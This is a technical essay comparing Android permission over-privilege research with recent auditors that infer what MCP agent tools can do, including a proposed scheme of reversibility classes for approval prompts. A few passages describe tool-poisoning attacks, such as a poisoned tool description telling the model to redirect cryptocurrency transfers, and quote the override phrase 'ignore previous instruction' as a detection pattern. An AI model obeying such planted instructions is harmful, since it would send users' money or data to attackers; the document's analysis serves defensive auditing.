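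A list of every call in the package, like Stowaway's, avoids the problem of missing starting points. It includes the text-message call in `doInBackground()` even if the analysis finds no path to it. But it also includes code the app never uses, and this is probably a bigger problem now than in 2011. The apps in Samhi and colleagues' sample contained an average of 132,687 methods, many of them in libraries that the app uses only in part. Each unused library function adds its permissions to R, which can hide permissions the app requests but doesn't need. An analyst looking for over-privilege may therefore prefer a call graph and accept some false warnings. The complete list is safer for finding what code can do beyond its declaration, because a person can examine an unnecessary entry but won't know to look for a missing one.

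## What the comparison found: over-privileged apps and why they occur

About a third of the Android apps that Felt and colleagues examined with Stowaway requested at least one permission they didn't need. The researchers downloaded 964 apps from Google's app store in October 2010: the 100 most popular paid apps, the 764 most popular free ones and 100 recent free additions. They used 24 of them to test and tune Stowaway, checked its results for another 40 by hand, and ran it on the remaining 900.

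### Checking 40 apps by hand

Stowaway flagged 18 of the 40 apps and reported 42 unnecessary permissions in them. For each warning, the researchers read the app's bytecode, looking for anything that might need the permission. If they found a candidate, they wrote more tests to see whether the map had missed a permission requirement. They also ran 10 of the 18 apps on their modified copy of Android, and the logged permission checks matched their reading of the code. They couldn't test all 18 this way, partly because some apps relied on servers that had since moved or changed.

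The review confirmed 39 of the 42 warnings, in 17 apps. The other three were false, a false-warning rate of 7%. All three occurred because the map lacked entries for shell commands, which two apps ran through Java's `Runtime.exec` method, and for web pages that ask for the phone's location. In each case, the need for a permission depended on the content of a command or a web page, so it could not be determined from the method's name alone.

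With only 42 warnings, the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 20%. The audit covered only the apps that Stowaway had flagged, so it doesn't show how many unneeded permissions the tool missed.

### Results for the other 900 apps

Stowaway flagged 323 of the 900 apps (35.8%) as over-privileged according to the paper's text, or 316 (35.1%) according to its table. It flagged 32.7% of the 795 apps without unresolved reflection, and most of the detailed findings concern this group of 795.

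Felt and colleagues lower this figure to 30.4% by assuming that 7% of the results are false. The 7% applies to warnings rather than apps, but this makes little difference here. The audit cleared only one of the 18 flagged apps, which would lower the figure to about 31%. The true share could also be higher than either estimate, because Stowaway treats permissions as needed even when they are used only by dead code or by provider operations that an app may never perform.

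Of the flagged apps, 56% had one extra permission and 94% had four or fewer. The most common was ACCESS_NETWORK_STATE, which 16% of the flagged apps requested unnecessarily, followed by READ_PHONE_STATE (13%) and ACCESS_WIFI_STATE (8%).

### Misleading names, copied code and leftovers

Felt and colleagues traced many of the extra permissions to particular mistakes. Some developers seem to have chosen permissions by name. One app requested MOUNT_UNMOUNT_FILESYSTEMS to receive the MEDIA_MOUNTED Intent, which doesn't require that permission. ACCESS_NETWORK_STATE and ACCESS_WIFI_STATE have similar names, and developers often request both when they need only one. Of the apps with an unneeded WiFi permission, 71% needed the network permission, and 32% of those with an unneeded network permission needed the WiFi one.

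Developers also confuse methods in the same class. Android's `Settings.Secure` class has methods for reading settings, which need no permission, and methods for changing them, which need WRITE_SETTINGS. Two of the 40 apps in the audit only read settings but requested WRITE_SETTINGS. The researchers recommend that Android's documentation list permissions for each method instead of for whole classes.

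Copied code can spread bad advice. One audited app requested ACCESS_WIFI_STATE to receive an Intent about changes in the WiFi connection, though it didn't need the permission. In May 2011, the third Google result for that Intent was a page on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, that wrongly said the permission was required.

Other unnecessary permissions are left over from earlier work. Among the over-privileged apps, 8% requested ACCESS_GPS or ACCESS_LOCATION, which Android had deprecated in 2008. All but one of these apps required a version of Android too recent to include either permission, so they did not need them to support older phones. Another 5% unnecessarily requested ACCESS_MOCK_LOCATION, which developers typically use only for testing. All of these apps also requested a real location permission, so their developers had probably tested the location features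 and forgotten to remove the test permission.

### When one app asks another to act

An app can also use a protected feature without holding the permission. Suppose the birthday app lets users add a photo to a greeting. If it controls the camera directly, it needs the CAMERA permission. But it can instead send an Intent to have the phone's own camera app take the picture. The camera app then makes the protected call, so it needs the permission and the birthday app doesn't. The birthday app's developer may still declare CAMERA because the app offers photos.

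Felt and colleagues call the app that does the work a deputy, and they found this mistake often:

| Unneeded permission | What the app asks another app to do | Share of apps with that unneeded permission |
|---|---|---|
| CAMERA | Take a picture | 81% |
| INTERNET | Open a web address in the browser | 82% |
| CALL_PHONE | Open the phone dialler | 44% |

In another case, an app asked Google's store app to install a second app. The first app requested INSTALL_PACKAGES, although only the store app needed that permission.

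The percentages come from small groups. About 6% of the 260 flagged apps without unresolved reflection had an unneeded CAMERA permission, so the 81% is probably about 13 of 16 apps. The researchers also don't say how often other apps open the camera app, so it's unclear how strongly doing so is linked to requesting CAMERA unnecessarily. Even so, a misunderstanding about deputies is a convincing explanation when an app requests CAMERA, never uses it directly and asks another app to take pictures.

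The analysis correctly reports CAMERA as unnecessary in such an app. But R contains only the permissions that the app itself needs, so it doesn't cover what the app can cause other apps to do. An app with an empty R could still open a website or start taking a picture through another app.

### Mistakes or deliberate over-asking

Felt and colleagues conclude that developers generally try to request the right permissions. Their main evidence is that most over-privileged apps have only one extra permission, whereas developers who requested permissions arbitrarily would probably have asked for many. Some extra permissions were also useless to the developer. For example, 9% of the over-privileged apps requested signature or system permissions that they didn't need and that standard versions of Android wouldn't grant.

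Duplicate requests are further evidence of carelessness. In *Curbing Android Permission Creep*, Vidas, Christin and Cranor examined 34,000 free apps from March 2011 and found that more than 4% listed the same permission more than once, which gains an app nothing. Duplicates were unusually common in some categories, such as racing games (76 of 216 apps), perhaps because a few developers had reused a faulty manifest in many apps.

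However, a developer who wants one kind of private data may need only one extra permission to get it. The mistakes that Felt and colleagues describe also don't account for every case. For example, the researchers don't explain the unneeded requests for READ_PHONE_STATE, the second most common extra permission.

They do suggest one reason a developer might deliberately request too many permissions. At the time, Android wouldn't update an app automatically if the new version requested more permissions, so a developer who expected to need a permission later could keep updates automatic by requesting it from the start. But Au and colleagues point out that a long list of permissions may discourage people from installing the app.

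Developers now have less reason to request permissions early. Android puts related permissions into groups, and *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (2026) confirms that in Android 16, once a user approves one permission in a group, an app can silently gain others in it. Of 2.24 million apps with more than one version, 17% had gained permissions this way. The apps may have needed these permissions, so the figure doesn't measure over-privilege.

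Google has also used automated warnings to tell developers about permission requests that seem unnecessary. The warnings appear in the Play Console, the website where developers manage their apps. *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2019) reports that 59% of the apps that received a warning later removed permissions. Many of the requests were therefore probably not essential, but they weren't necessarily mistakes, because developers who had asked for too much on purpose might also remove permissions after a warning from Google.

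Over-privilege is a poor test for malicious apps, because an app that spies on its users needs the permissions it uses to spy. Vidas and colleagues give the example of a battery monitor that requests GPS access. If its code reads the phone's location, their tool treats the request as legitimate, even if the user doesn't expect it.

### Are common permissions easier to get right?

Developers make proportionally fewer mistakes with popular permissions, according to Stevens, Ganz and colleagues (2013), in *Asking for (and about) Permissions Used by Android Apps*. They ran Stowaway on 10,300 free apps and counted how many apps requested each permission and how many of those didn't need it. Stevens and colleagues give these examples, to which the last column adds the rate:

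| Permission | Apps requesting it | Apps that didn't need it | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTERNET | 9,789 | 193 | 2% |
| WAKE_LOCK (keeps the phone awake) | 4,947 | 259 | 5% |
| CAMERA | 1,244 | 260 | 21% |

Across all permissions, the number of unneeded requests grew roughly as the number of requests to the power 0.59, so a permission with ten times as many requests would have only about four times as many unneeded ones. The researchers also derived two measures from the structure of Stowaway's map, called influence and interference, but neither predicted which permissions developers would misuse.

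Stevens and colleagues also counted Stack Overflow questions about each permission up to August 2012. More popular permissions attracted more questions, though again less than proportionally. A permission requested a hundred times as often had about ten times as many questions. The researchers conclude that forums like this give developers adequate documentation. But counting questions and answers doesn't show whether the answers are correct, and Felt and colleagues had found a wrong answer near the top of Google's results.

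Practice and good advice may explain part of the pattern, but permissions also differ in how often apps need them. Almost any app that displays online content or advertising needs INTERNET, so few apps could request it unnecessarily. Apps can often take pictures without CAMERA by using a deputy, which may explain why its rate of unnecessary requests is so much higher.

### Unneeded permissions in recent apps

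In 2026, unneeded permissions were still common in very popular apps. Liao and Xing (2026), in *Many a Little Makes a Mickle*, tried to analyse the latest versions of 14,237 apps with at least 10 million downloads. They succeeded with 9,875, and most of the failures were large apps that exceeded the ten-minute limit. They flagged 19.8% of the analysed apps (1,952), which had 3,497 unneeded permissions in total.

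The researchers checked 30 of the flagged apps by hand and confirmed that 23 had unneeded permissions. Of the 41 warnings about individual permissions in these apps, 12 were false. That rate, 29%, is about four times the rate in Stowaway's audit. If the sample is representative, the tool correctly detected an unneeded permission in about 15% of the 9,875 apps. The researchers didn't estimate how many other apps with unneeded permissions it missed.

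Liao and Xing attribute the false warnings mainly to incomplete permission maps that don't cover recent changes to Android. The call graphs may also have contributed, because Liao and Xing built them with FlowDroid, which missed many of the methods that ran in tests by Samhi and colleagues.

About 40% of the unneeded permissions gave access to personal data, and another 20% let an app interrupt the user or control other apps. Most of the rest were system permissions that ordinary apps generally can't obtain. Outdated permissions made up 8%, and one of them, BROADCAST_STICKY, appeared in 248 flagged apps although Android 5.0 had deprecated it. The researchers advise developers to be careful when reusing manifest templates and to remove a permission along with the feature that needed it.

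### Why the rates differ so much

Other studies report anything from about a third of apps to nearly all of them. Wei, Gomez and colleagues, in *Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem*, followed popular apps for at least three years, and *Beyond Google Play* (2018) compared Google's store with Chinese ones. Their results appear here with those of the other studies:

| Study | Apps | Share flagged |
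|---|---|---|
| Liao and Xing | 9,875 with at least 10 million downloads | 19.8% |
| Felt and colleagues | 900, mostly popular | 35.8% |
| PScout | 1,260 from Google's market | 43% |
| Wei and colleagues | 237 popular apps, in 1,703 versions | 44.8% |
| *Beyond Google Play* | Google Play | About 65% |
| *Beyond Google Play* | Chinese app stores | About 82% |
| Li and colleagues, with earlier Java maps | 9,475 from Google Play and 937 preinstalled | About 96% |

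The studies used different maps and examined different kinds of apps, so the fall from 35.8% in 2011 to 19.8% in 2026 doesn't show that developers have become more careful. Liao and Xing had incomplete maps, which should have raised their rate, but they also reused earlier work that included PScout, whose many false entries can hide unneeded permissions and so lower the rate. Those false entries could be one reason Liao and Xing's rate is so far below the 96% that Li and colleagues obtained with Arcade and Axplorer.

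The measured rate of over-privilege depends on which apps are studied, even when the tool stays the same. Wei and colleagues used Stowaway but kept only apps with at least one version in every year from 2009 to 2012. Over that period, 19.6% of the apps became over-privileged, 25.2% were over-privileged throughout, and 11.6% stopped being over-privileged. They report that 66% of preinstalled apps, which can hold more powerful permissions, were over-privileged. Rates also differ greatly between app stores. In two Chinese stores, 25PP and App China, more than 95% of apps requested at least one permission they didn't use.

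Some of the increase that Wei and colleagues observed may have come from an outdated map. Stowaway's published map covers Android 2.2, but Android added the NFC permission in version 2.3. This permission was among those that apps most often added when they became over-privileged. If the map had no entry for it, Stowaway would have reported the permission as unnecessary even in apps that used it.

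Third-party libraries affect both the permissions an app requests and the permissions its code uses. *Analysis of Longitudinal Changes in Privacy Behavior of Android Applications* (2021) found that 50.0% of the more recent apps used at least one sensitive permission, but only 44.8% did so in their own code. The other 5.2% used them only through libraries, so an analysis that left out library code would wrongly report those permissions as unnecessary.

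Libraries can also add permissions that the developer never asked for. *DPerm* (2017) describes an app in which Android's build system had put an unneeded permission in the manifest because the app linked to certain libraries. By contrast, *Security and Privacy Assessment of U.S. and Non-U.S. Android E-Commerce Applications* (2025) found many permissions that apps used in their code but didn't declare in their manifests, often because of third-party libraries. The most common was READ_PROFILE, with 77 cases. These apps weren't necessarily broken, because the undeclared permissions could be used only by library code for features that the apps never use.

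An extra permission may also be unnecessary on one version of Android but needed on another. Solanki and colleagues note that at least seven versions have been in use at the same time since 2014, so a manifest may have to serve both old and new phones. *DPerm* treats an unneeded permission as a problem only on versions before Android 6, which introduced run-time requests. But in 14 of the over-privileged apps it describes, the extra permission belonged to the same group as one the app used, so an attacker who took over the app might be able to request the extra permission without the user seeing a prompt.

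Some studies judge whether a permission is necessary by the app's stated purpose rather than its code. *Bad Diagnosis* (2026) reports that 69% of 10,036 medical apps requested a permission that their store descriptions didn't justify. *(Mis-)Informed Consent* (2026) counts an app as over-permissioned if it requests more than one dangerous permission unrelated to its claimed function. By either definition, a permission can be excessive even if the code uses it. If the birthday app's description didn't mention contacts, the medical-app method could count READ_CONTACTS as unjustified, while Stowaway would correctly find that the app needs it.

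## How current auditors infer what an agent tool can do from its code

Many of the systems that researchers built in 2025 and 2026 to audit agent tools look for security flaws, but to put a tool in a consequence class, an analyst needs to know its capabilities, the kinds of action its code can take. A weather tool that passes its input to Python's `eval()` has a serious flaw, because an attacker could use it to run any code, even though its author only meant it to fetch forecasts. A tool that empties a folder, as its description promises, may have no flaw, but a client should still ask before running it. A clean result from an audit that looks for flaws therefore doesn't mean that a tool is read only.

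### Finding the tools

An MCP server is an ordinary program, so an auditor first has to work out which of its functions are tools. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, describe how their program, MCPInspect, does this. It turns each Python, JavaScript or TypeScript file into a syntax tree, a structured representation of the code, and looks for the usual ways of registering a tool:

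| Language | With the FastMCP framework | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Python | A function marked `@mcp.tool()` | `Tool` objects inside a function marked `@server.list_tools()` |
| JavaScript or TypeScript | A call to `server.addTool()` | Tool definitions passed to `setRequestHandler` |

The Python marks are decorators, lines above a function that change how the program treats it. A file-cleaning tool might look like this:

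```
from cleanup import remove_old_files

@mcp.tool()
def clean_folder(path: str):
    """Tidy up a folder."""
    remove_old_files(path)
```

The deletion happens in `cleanup.py`, so an auditor that read only the file with the decorator could mistake the tool for a harmless one. Some servers register all their tools in one file and implement them in others. MCPInspect therefore lists the local files that the registration file imports, searches them for each tool's code, and then traces the other functions that this code calls.

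It can't yet extract tools that a server registers by looping through a list of functions, because no single line names both the tool and its function. Reflection in Android apps poses a similar difficulty, since there too the target is a value that the program works out as it runs.

Li and Gao collected 52,539 server listings from four registries in mid-2025, and their percentages imply that MCPInspect extracted tools from about 31,000 of them. They didn't measure how many tools MCPInspect overlooked, and the number of remaining listings doesn't show this, because some were duplicates, led to deleted code or had no tools.

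### Matching code against a rulebook

Once an auditor has the code, the simplest way to find capabilities is to search for telltale text. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, present mcp-sec-audit, which searches Python code and tool descriptions. Its rulebook sorts keywords and text patterns into capability families, such as `file_read`, `file_write`, `network_outbound` and `command_exec`, and gives severity weights. One of the patterns it looks for is `open(..., 'w')`, which opens a file for writing. Suppose a server has this tool:

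```
@mcp.tool()
def save_note(path: str, text: str):
    with open(path, 'w') as f:
        f.write(text)
```

The analysis goes from the code to a recommendation in four steps:

1. The pattern matches the line that contains `open(path, 'w')`.
2. The rulebook places the match in the `file_write` family, and mcp-sec-audit records the capability with a confidence score.
3. It multiplies the confidence of each capability by its weight, adds the results and converts the total to a risk level, from low to critical.
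4. It looks up advice for the capability. For file access, the advice is to give the server only the directories it needs, preferably read-only.

A read-only directory would stop `save_note` from saving notes. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard acknowledge that the recommendations are generic.

They also acknowledge that text patterns can match harmless code and miss indirect calls. If the tool's author had written `open(path, mode)` and set `mode` to `'w'` elsewhere, this pattern wouldn't match. It would still match the original text in a function that no tool calls. A match shows that the server's code contains a write, but not which of its tools can reach it.

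To confirm findings, mcp-sec-audit can run the server in an isolated Docker container. A fuzzer calls the tools with hostile arguments, such as shell commands or paths outside the expected folder, while a monitor in the Linux kernel records commands, file accesses and network connections. This works for servers written in any programming language, but like Stowaway's tests, it reveals only behaviour that the chosen calls trigger.

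Huang, Huang and Milani Fard tested the rules on a malicious file they had written themselves, and the rules found all three planted capabilities. They also tested the rules on 491 samples from MCPTox, a benchmark of tool poisoning attacks, which hide instructions to the model in a tool's description. At least one rule matched 367 samples (75%). The reported 100% detection rate for samples containing a capability indicator is true by definition, because an indicator is whatever the rules look for.

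The benchmark has no labels for what each tool can do, so it can't show whether a report of `file_write` was correct. Of the 663 matches, 283 belonged to families such as `prompt_injection` and `tool_sequence_hijack`, which cover manipulative text rather than capabilities.

The last test used nine deliberately vulnerable servers from a public collection. The text search found capabilities in both Python servers but in none of the seven JavaScript servers, because it doesn't support JavaScript. The sandbox flagged all nine. However, five of the JavaScript servers received the same score, 60.7, although their planted problems ranged from a misleading package name to outdated libraries. The monitor may have recorded activity common to JavaScript servers, such as reading files at start-up, instead of the planted problems. Testing harmless servers would have settled this, but the collection has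 none.

In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) built something closer to a permission map. After reading servers' code by hand, they defined four kinds of resource and compiled a database that assigns calls to them. For example, it assigns `open()` to files, `connect()` to the network, `subprocess.call()` to the system and `malloc()` to memory. Their program parses each server's code, finds the calls and looks them up in the database. If it can't parse a file, it matches text patterns instead.

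Of the 2,562 servers, the program found network calls in 1,438, system calls in 1,237, file calls in 613 and memory calls in 25. The researchers didn't check these results against any reference labels. They also skipped third-party libraries, so the program can miss a file operation that happens inside one. Because the database puts reading and writing in the same category, a match can't show whether a tool changes anything.

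Li, Li and colleagues conclude that less popular servers use dangerous calls more aggressively, because they attribute 1,837 calls to servers with ten GitHub stars or fewer. But the totals for all the popularity bands add up to 2,562, the number of servers, so they appear to count servers instead of calls. If so, file and system calls are more common in the more popular servers. From the least popular servers to those with 1,001 to 10,000 stars, the share with file calls rises from 20% to 62%, and the share with system calls rises from 45% to 91%.

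### Searching for flaws

After locating the tools, MCPInspect runs Semgrep, a general-purpose code scanner, with its standard security rules, and checks whether each flaw Semgrep reports lies in a tool's code. It also searches tool descriptions for suspicious phrases, such as variants of "ignore previous instruction". It does not list the tools' capabilities.

MCPInspect reported exploitable flaws in 833 servers. Li and Gao inspected 41 of the 377 flagged servers from one registry and counted a warning as correct if a tool's argument reached a dangerous operation without any check. By that standard, 37 of the 41 were correct, including one for a server whose charting tool passed its argument straight to `eval()`. Li and Gao judged the warnings themselves and didn't estimate how many vulnerable servers MCPInspect missed.

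*MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to a smaller sample of 222 Python repositories and found a much higher rate of problems. It used several analysers and translated their findings into a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. Of the 222 repositories, 191 (86%) had at least one weakness. The catalogue describes programming mistakes, so an entry can show that a server handles input unsafely but not that its tools send emails or delete records.

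Agent Audit, from Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Audit*, adds rules designed for agents. It recognises 12 ways of declaring a tool in Python and treats a finding inside a tool as more credible than one elsewhere, with a starting confidence of 0.90 instead of 0.55. It then follows untrusted data through the function:

1. Mark the function's arguments, replies from a language model and data from web requests as untrusted.
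2. Build a graph of how values move through the function.
3. Look for steps that make the data safer, such as `shlex.quote()`, which stops a shell from treating an argument as part of a command. If there is one, multiply the confidence by 0.20.
4. Check whether the untrusted data can reach a dangerous call, such as `eval()` or `subprocess.run()`.

Agent Audit hides findings with a confidence below 0.30. Suppose a tool quotes a folder's name with `shlex.quote()` and then runs a shell command that deletes the folder. If nothing else affects the score, the confidence is 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18, so Agent Audit hides the finding. Hiding it is reasonable in a search for flaws, because an attacker can't use the folder's name to add a second command. But an analyst assigning consequence classes would still need to know that the tool deletes the folder.

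The tracking also doesn't continue from one function into another. In the `clean_folder` example, Agent Audit would detect that the path is passed to `remove_old_files()` but wouldn't follow it to the deletion.

Agent Audit's most useful addition for judging capabilities may be its analysis of configuration files, which record how a client starts each server. It reads nine configuration formats and looks for problems such as overly broad file access or a missing sandbox. A tool that writes files can do far less damage if its server can reach only one project folder, and the tool's code often doesn't show which folders a user has allowed the server to reach.

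Zhang and colleagues evaluated Agent Audit on a benchmark they built from 22 samples, in which experts had marked 42 vulnerabilities. Agent Audit found 40 and raised six false alarms, while Semgrep found ten and raised none. The comparison favours Agent Audit because the same team designed its rules and the benchmark. Ten of the 42 vulnerabilities concern MCP configuration, which Semgrep did not cover, and another 12 are exposed credentials. More than half the benchmark therefore does not test what a tool's code does with its input.

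### AgentBound: manifests from a language model

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) copies Android more directly. It gives each MCP server a manifest that lists the server's capabilities, and runs the server in a container that blocks everything else. A language model writes the manifest from the server's code and documentation.

The researchers started with Android's permissions. They collected 16 uses of AI agents from 11 papers, such as tutoring and fraud detection, and matched the actions in each to the nearest permissions. For example, they matched retrieving web pages to the INTERNET permission. Since most MCP servers run on desktop computers, they compared the resulting list with macOS's permissions, removed permissions for phone hardware and merged similar ones. They then added capabilities that desktop programs need, such as running commands and reading environment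 variables, which often contain passwords or access keys.

The published list has 18 capabilities, including separate ones for reading, writing and deleting files. Bühler and colleagues say an implementation may treat writing and deleting as one capability, which may be why the evaluation counts only 17. The distinction between writing and deleting matters for consequence classes because a new file is usually easy to remove and a deleted one may be impossible to recover.

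To produce a manifest, AgentBound uses two OpenAI models:

1. GPT-5 mini examines the server's code and documentation and lists the capabilities it needs, with a reason for each. It does this five times, because its answers vary.
2. The program rejects any capability that isn't in the vocabulary or has no reason.
3. GPT-5 compares the five lists with the code and combines them into a final manifest.

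The models infer what each call does from what they learned in training, not from a table that links calls to capabilities. This lets them interpret unfamiliar code but leaves no list of entries to inspect or correct. They also skip the code of the libraries that a server depends on, to keep the amount of text manageable.

Bühler and colleagues generated manifests for 296 of the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars on PulseMCP, an MCP directory, once with their own vocabulary and once with Android's full list of permissions. This cost $99.25 in total, or about 17 cents per manifest. In the manifests using their own vocabulary, 83% of the servers needed outgoing network access, 80% read environment variables, 74% read files and 49% wrote them.

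By comparison, Li, Li and colleagues found network calls in 54% of the servers with more than 100 stars and file calls in 56%. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that the hand-built database lacks some calls, or that the model lists too many capabilities.

### How AgentBound's manifests were graded

Bühler and colleagues first posted the manifests for 96 servers on the projects' GitHub pages and asked the developers whether they were correct and complete. About three-quarters never replied. Developers accepted 17 manifests, rejected four and were still discussing another four. The reported accuracy of 80.9% matches 17 acceptances out of 21 final answers. With so few answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 92%, even if the developers who replied were typical.

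The rejections and comments mostly concerned manifests that allowed too much. One developer said that a server didn't need to read files, because it only used web services. Another wanted the manifest to allow access only to particular environment variables instead of all of them. No developer named a missing capability, so Bühler and colleagues report 100% recall, meaning that the manifests omitted nothing. But a maintainer who replies "It's accurate, thanks" may not have searched the code for omissions.

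The second check did find some. Two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 of the servers, spending eight hours each on 24. They divided the servers between them, so they couldn't measure how often two people would agree. With 17 capabilities for each of 48 servers, there were 816 yes-or-no decisions:

| Result | Decisions |
|---|---|
| The generated and handwritten manifests agreed | 787 |
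| The generated manifest lacked a capability | 23 |
| The generated manifest had an extra capability | 6 |

The 96.4% agreement includes many easy decisions, such as whether a database server uses Bluetooth. But 20 of the 48 servers' manifests contained at least one error. The worst, for a server called Clerk, left out four capabilities.

Bühler and colleagues also report a precision of 0.94 (the share of listed capabilities that were correct) and a recall of 0.96 (the share of needed capabilities that were listed). These figures don't fit their counts. Precision can be lower than recall only if there are more extra capabilities than missing ones, but they counted almost four times as many missing as extra. In the full set of 296 servers, the four most common capabilities alone average nearly three per server. If the 48 servers needed three or four each, the model missed more than a tenth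 of the needed capabilities, which would put recall below 0.9.

In AgentBound, as on Android, a tool fails if the manifest lacks a capability it needs. If a client used the same manifest only to decide when to ask for approval, the tool would carry out the unlisted action without approval.

The container can't prevent harmful actions that its permissions allow. In one test, a poisoned description included instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to an attacker's address. AgentBound didn't stop this, because the payment tool was using network access it legitimately needed. Each manifest also covers a whole server, so an email server's tools for searching and sending would share one list of capabilities.

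In the run with Android's full vocabulary, the model gave permissions such as READ_SMS to some servers that control a phone from a computer through Android's debugging connection. Bühler and colleagues count these as errors, because the server itself only runs a command on the computer. But for choosing a consequence class, a capability that describes the effect on the phone, such as "reads text messages", may be more useful than "runs commands", which could mean almost anything.

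### Testing a file policy for each tool

A capability such as "reads files" also leaves out which files. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, try to infer this for individual tools. Their system, MCP-FSD, asks a language model to draft a policy from the tool's description, its arguments and the settings that start the server. The policy lists the paths the tool should be able to read and those it should also be able to change. MCP-FSD then adds paths that the code needs, and tests the policy by running the tool:

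1. It plants a file of fake credentials outside the permitted paths, and calls the tool without a sandbox, using an argument that points to the file. If the reply contains the credentials, the tool can reach beyond its policy.
2. It makes a normal call in a sandbox that enforces the policy. The call should succeed.
3. It repeats the hostile call in the sandbox, where the credentials should no longer appear.

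One tool that failed the first test was `git_add`, from Anthropic's MCP server for Git, a program that tracks changes to files. The tool prepares files for saving in a repository, and its code passes their names to a library with `repo.index.add(files)`. The library read the files without checking that they were inside the repository. A second tool, `git_diff_staged`, could then return their contents, including secret keys. Anthropic's code doesn't call `open()` here, so a rule that matches only `open()` calls would miss the file read. The flaw has since been fixed.

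Huang, Tang and colleagues catalogued 21,097 servers and obtained static results for 4,292. They confirmed 150 cases in which a tool exceeded its inferred policy. A confirmed case is strong evidence that the tool can reach the planted file. Whether it should have that access depends on the policy, and they didn't measure how often the inferred policies were right.

They checked two of their classifiers against hand-labelled samples. One looks for tools that can reach files beyond their stated purpose. In a sample of 300 tools, it found 199 of the 205 that could and wrongly flagged one of the other 95. Assigning consequence classes requires a similar comparison between what a tool's author declares and what its code can do, but this classifier covers only files. The sample also had an unusually large share of tools that could reach such files, so in a more typical collection a larger share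 of the classifier's flags would probably be false alarms.

A policy based partly on a tool's code can also permit bad behaviour. MCP-FSD extends its draft policy to cover paths it finds in the code, so a malicious author might get a secret file permitted by writing its path in the code. Android analyses could accept an app's excessive permissions in the same way.

Huang, Tang and colleagues describe two related systems. DCIChecker gives extracts from a tool's code to a language model and asks it to find where the code and the tool's description disagree, including effects that the description omits. MCP-SandboxScan runs tools in a restricted environment and checks whether outside data, such as a file's contents, appears in their output.

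### What plays the part of the permission map

The Android researchers could derive their maps from permission checks that Google had already put in the framework. The builders of these auditors had no such checks to trace, so they wrote lists themselves, borrowed them or relied on a language model:

| System | What links code to a result | Where it came from | What the result distinguishes |
|---|---|---|---|
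| mcp-sec-audit | Keywords and text patterns | A rulebook written for the tool | Reading and writing files, running commands, incoming and outgoing connections |
| Li, Li and colleagues | A database of calls | The researchers' own selection | Files, network, system and memory |
| MCPInspect | Semgrep's rules | Semgrep's standard rule sets | Types of security flaw |
| Agent Audit | 57 rules and a list of dangerous calls | The researchers, guided by a public list of agent risks | Types of security flaw |
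| AgentBound | A language model's judgement | Training, limited to a vocabulary based on Android's | 18 capabilities, including deleting files |
| MCP-FSD | A language model's judgement and test runs | A separate policy for each tool | Which files a tool may read or change |

None of these results separates reversible actions from irreversible ones. For example, a tool that fetches a weather forecast and one that sends an email may both make an ordinary web request. AgentBound would give both tools' servers the same capability, `mcp.ac.network.client`, although the first tool only reads data and the second acts on the outside world.

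## Where the Android precedent holds for agent tools and where it fails

An analyst who wanted to assign consequence classes would need a new map, one that records which actions people can undo. Using it would be simple, at least on paper. Consider this mail tool from an MCP server written in Python:

```
def do_archive(thread_id):
    mail.move(thread_id, "Archive")

def do_delete(thread_id):
    mail.purge(thread_id)

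@mcp.tool()
def tidy_thread(thread_id: str, action: str):
    """Tidy up a mail thread."""
    thread = mail.read(thread_id)
    handler = globals()["do_" + action]
    handler(thread_id)
    requests.post(LOG_URL, json={"subject": thread.subject})
```

The tool reads a thread, then archives it or permanently deletes it, depending on `action`. It chooses by joining `do_` to the value of `action` and looking up the result in `globals()`, Python's table of the names available in a file. It then posts the thread's subject to a web service. Suppose the user's company runs that service as a log, and anyone there can remove an entry.

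### Computing the label

Number the classes 1 for read only, 2 for a reversible change and 3 for an irreversible or outward-facing action. Write C for the set of calls the tool can reach and k(c) for the class that the map gives call c. The tool's label is the highest class among its calls:

L = max k(c) over every call c in C

A complete map puts `mail.read()` in class 1, `mail.move()` and the post to the log in class 2, and `mail.purge()` in class 3. The label is therefore 3, and the client holds the tool's calls for approval. A second tool on the same server, `show_thread`, calls only `mail.read()`, so its label is 1.

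| Case | `tidy_thread` | `show_thread` |
|---|---|---|
| Complete map, every call found | 3 | 1 |
| Missing entry for `mail.purge()` | 2 | 1 |
| False entry that puts `mail.read()` in class 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Computed call unresolved and ignored | 2 | 1 |
| Computed call unresolved and put in class 3 | 3 | 1 |

When the entry is missing, the most serious actions left are archiving and logging, so the client runs the tool without asking, even when it deletes a thread. The false entry doesn't affect `tidy_thread`, which was already in the top class, but it raises the class of `show_thread` and every other tool that reads mail.

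If the analysis ignores the computed call, C contains neither handler and the label depends only on the log entry. Putting the unresolved call in class 3 gives the right label here, but it would give the same label if the file had no `do_delete` function.

Some missing entries do no harm. If `tidy_thread` also sent an email, its label would still be 3 even if the entry for `mail.purge()` were missing. Android apps have the same protection when two calls need the same permission, but a tool that does one small job is less likely than an app to contain a second dangerous call.

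### What a wrong label costs

If an Android developer acts on a false warning, a feature breaks, but no one gains any access because Android still does its own permission check. A client that relies on labels has no second check, so when a missing entry makes a label too low, the call runs without approval.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, measured how often something else would stop the call. They define a tool as destructive if it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands, which is close to class 3. From 1,000 repositories in the official MCP registry, they estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server. Of the 41 open-source clients and agent-building kits they examined, 32 had no approval step by default. Half of those 32 were kits, whose makers leave approval to the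 developers who use them.

A false entry costs the user an unnecessary prompt. That is a small price for one tool, but taking the maximum makes labels very sensitive to false entries. Suppose a map wrongly puts 1% of harmless calls in class 3, and a harmless tool can reach 100 calls. If the errors fell at random, the chance that at least one affected the tool would be

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

For a tool that reaches ten calls, the chance would be about 10%. With enough false entries, nearly every tool ends up in the top class, and the labels no longer help the client decide when to ask. In an Android analysis, by contrast, a false entry adds one permission to R and doesn't change the results for the others.

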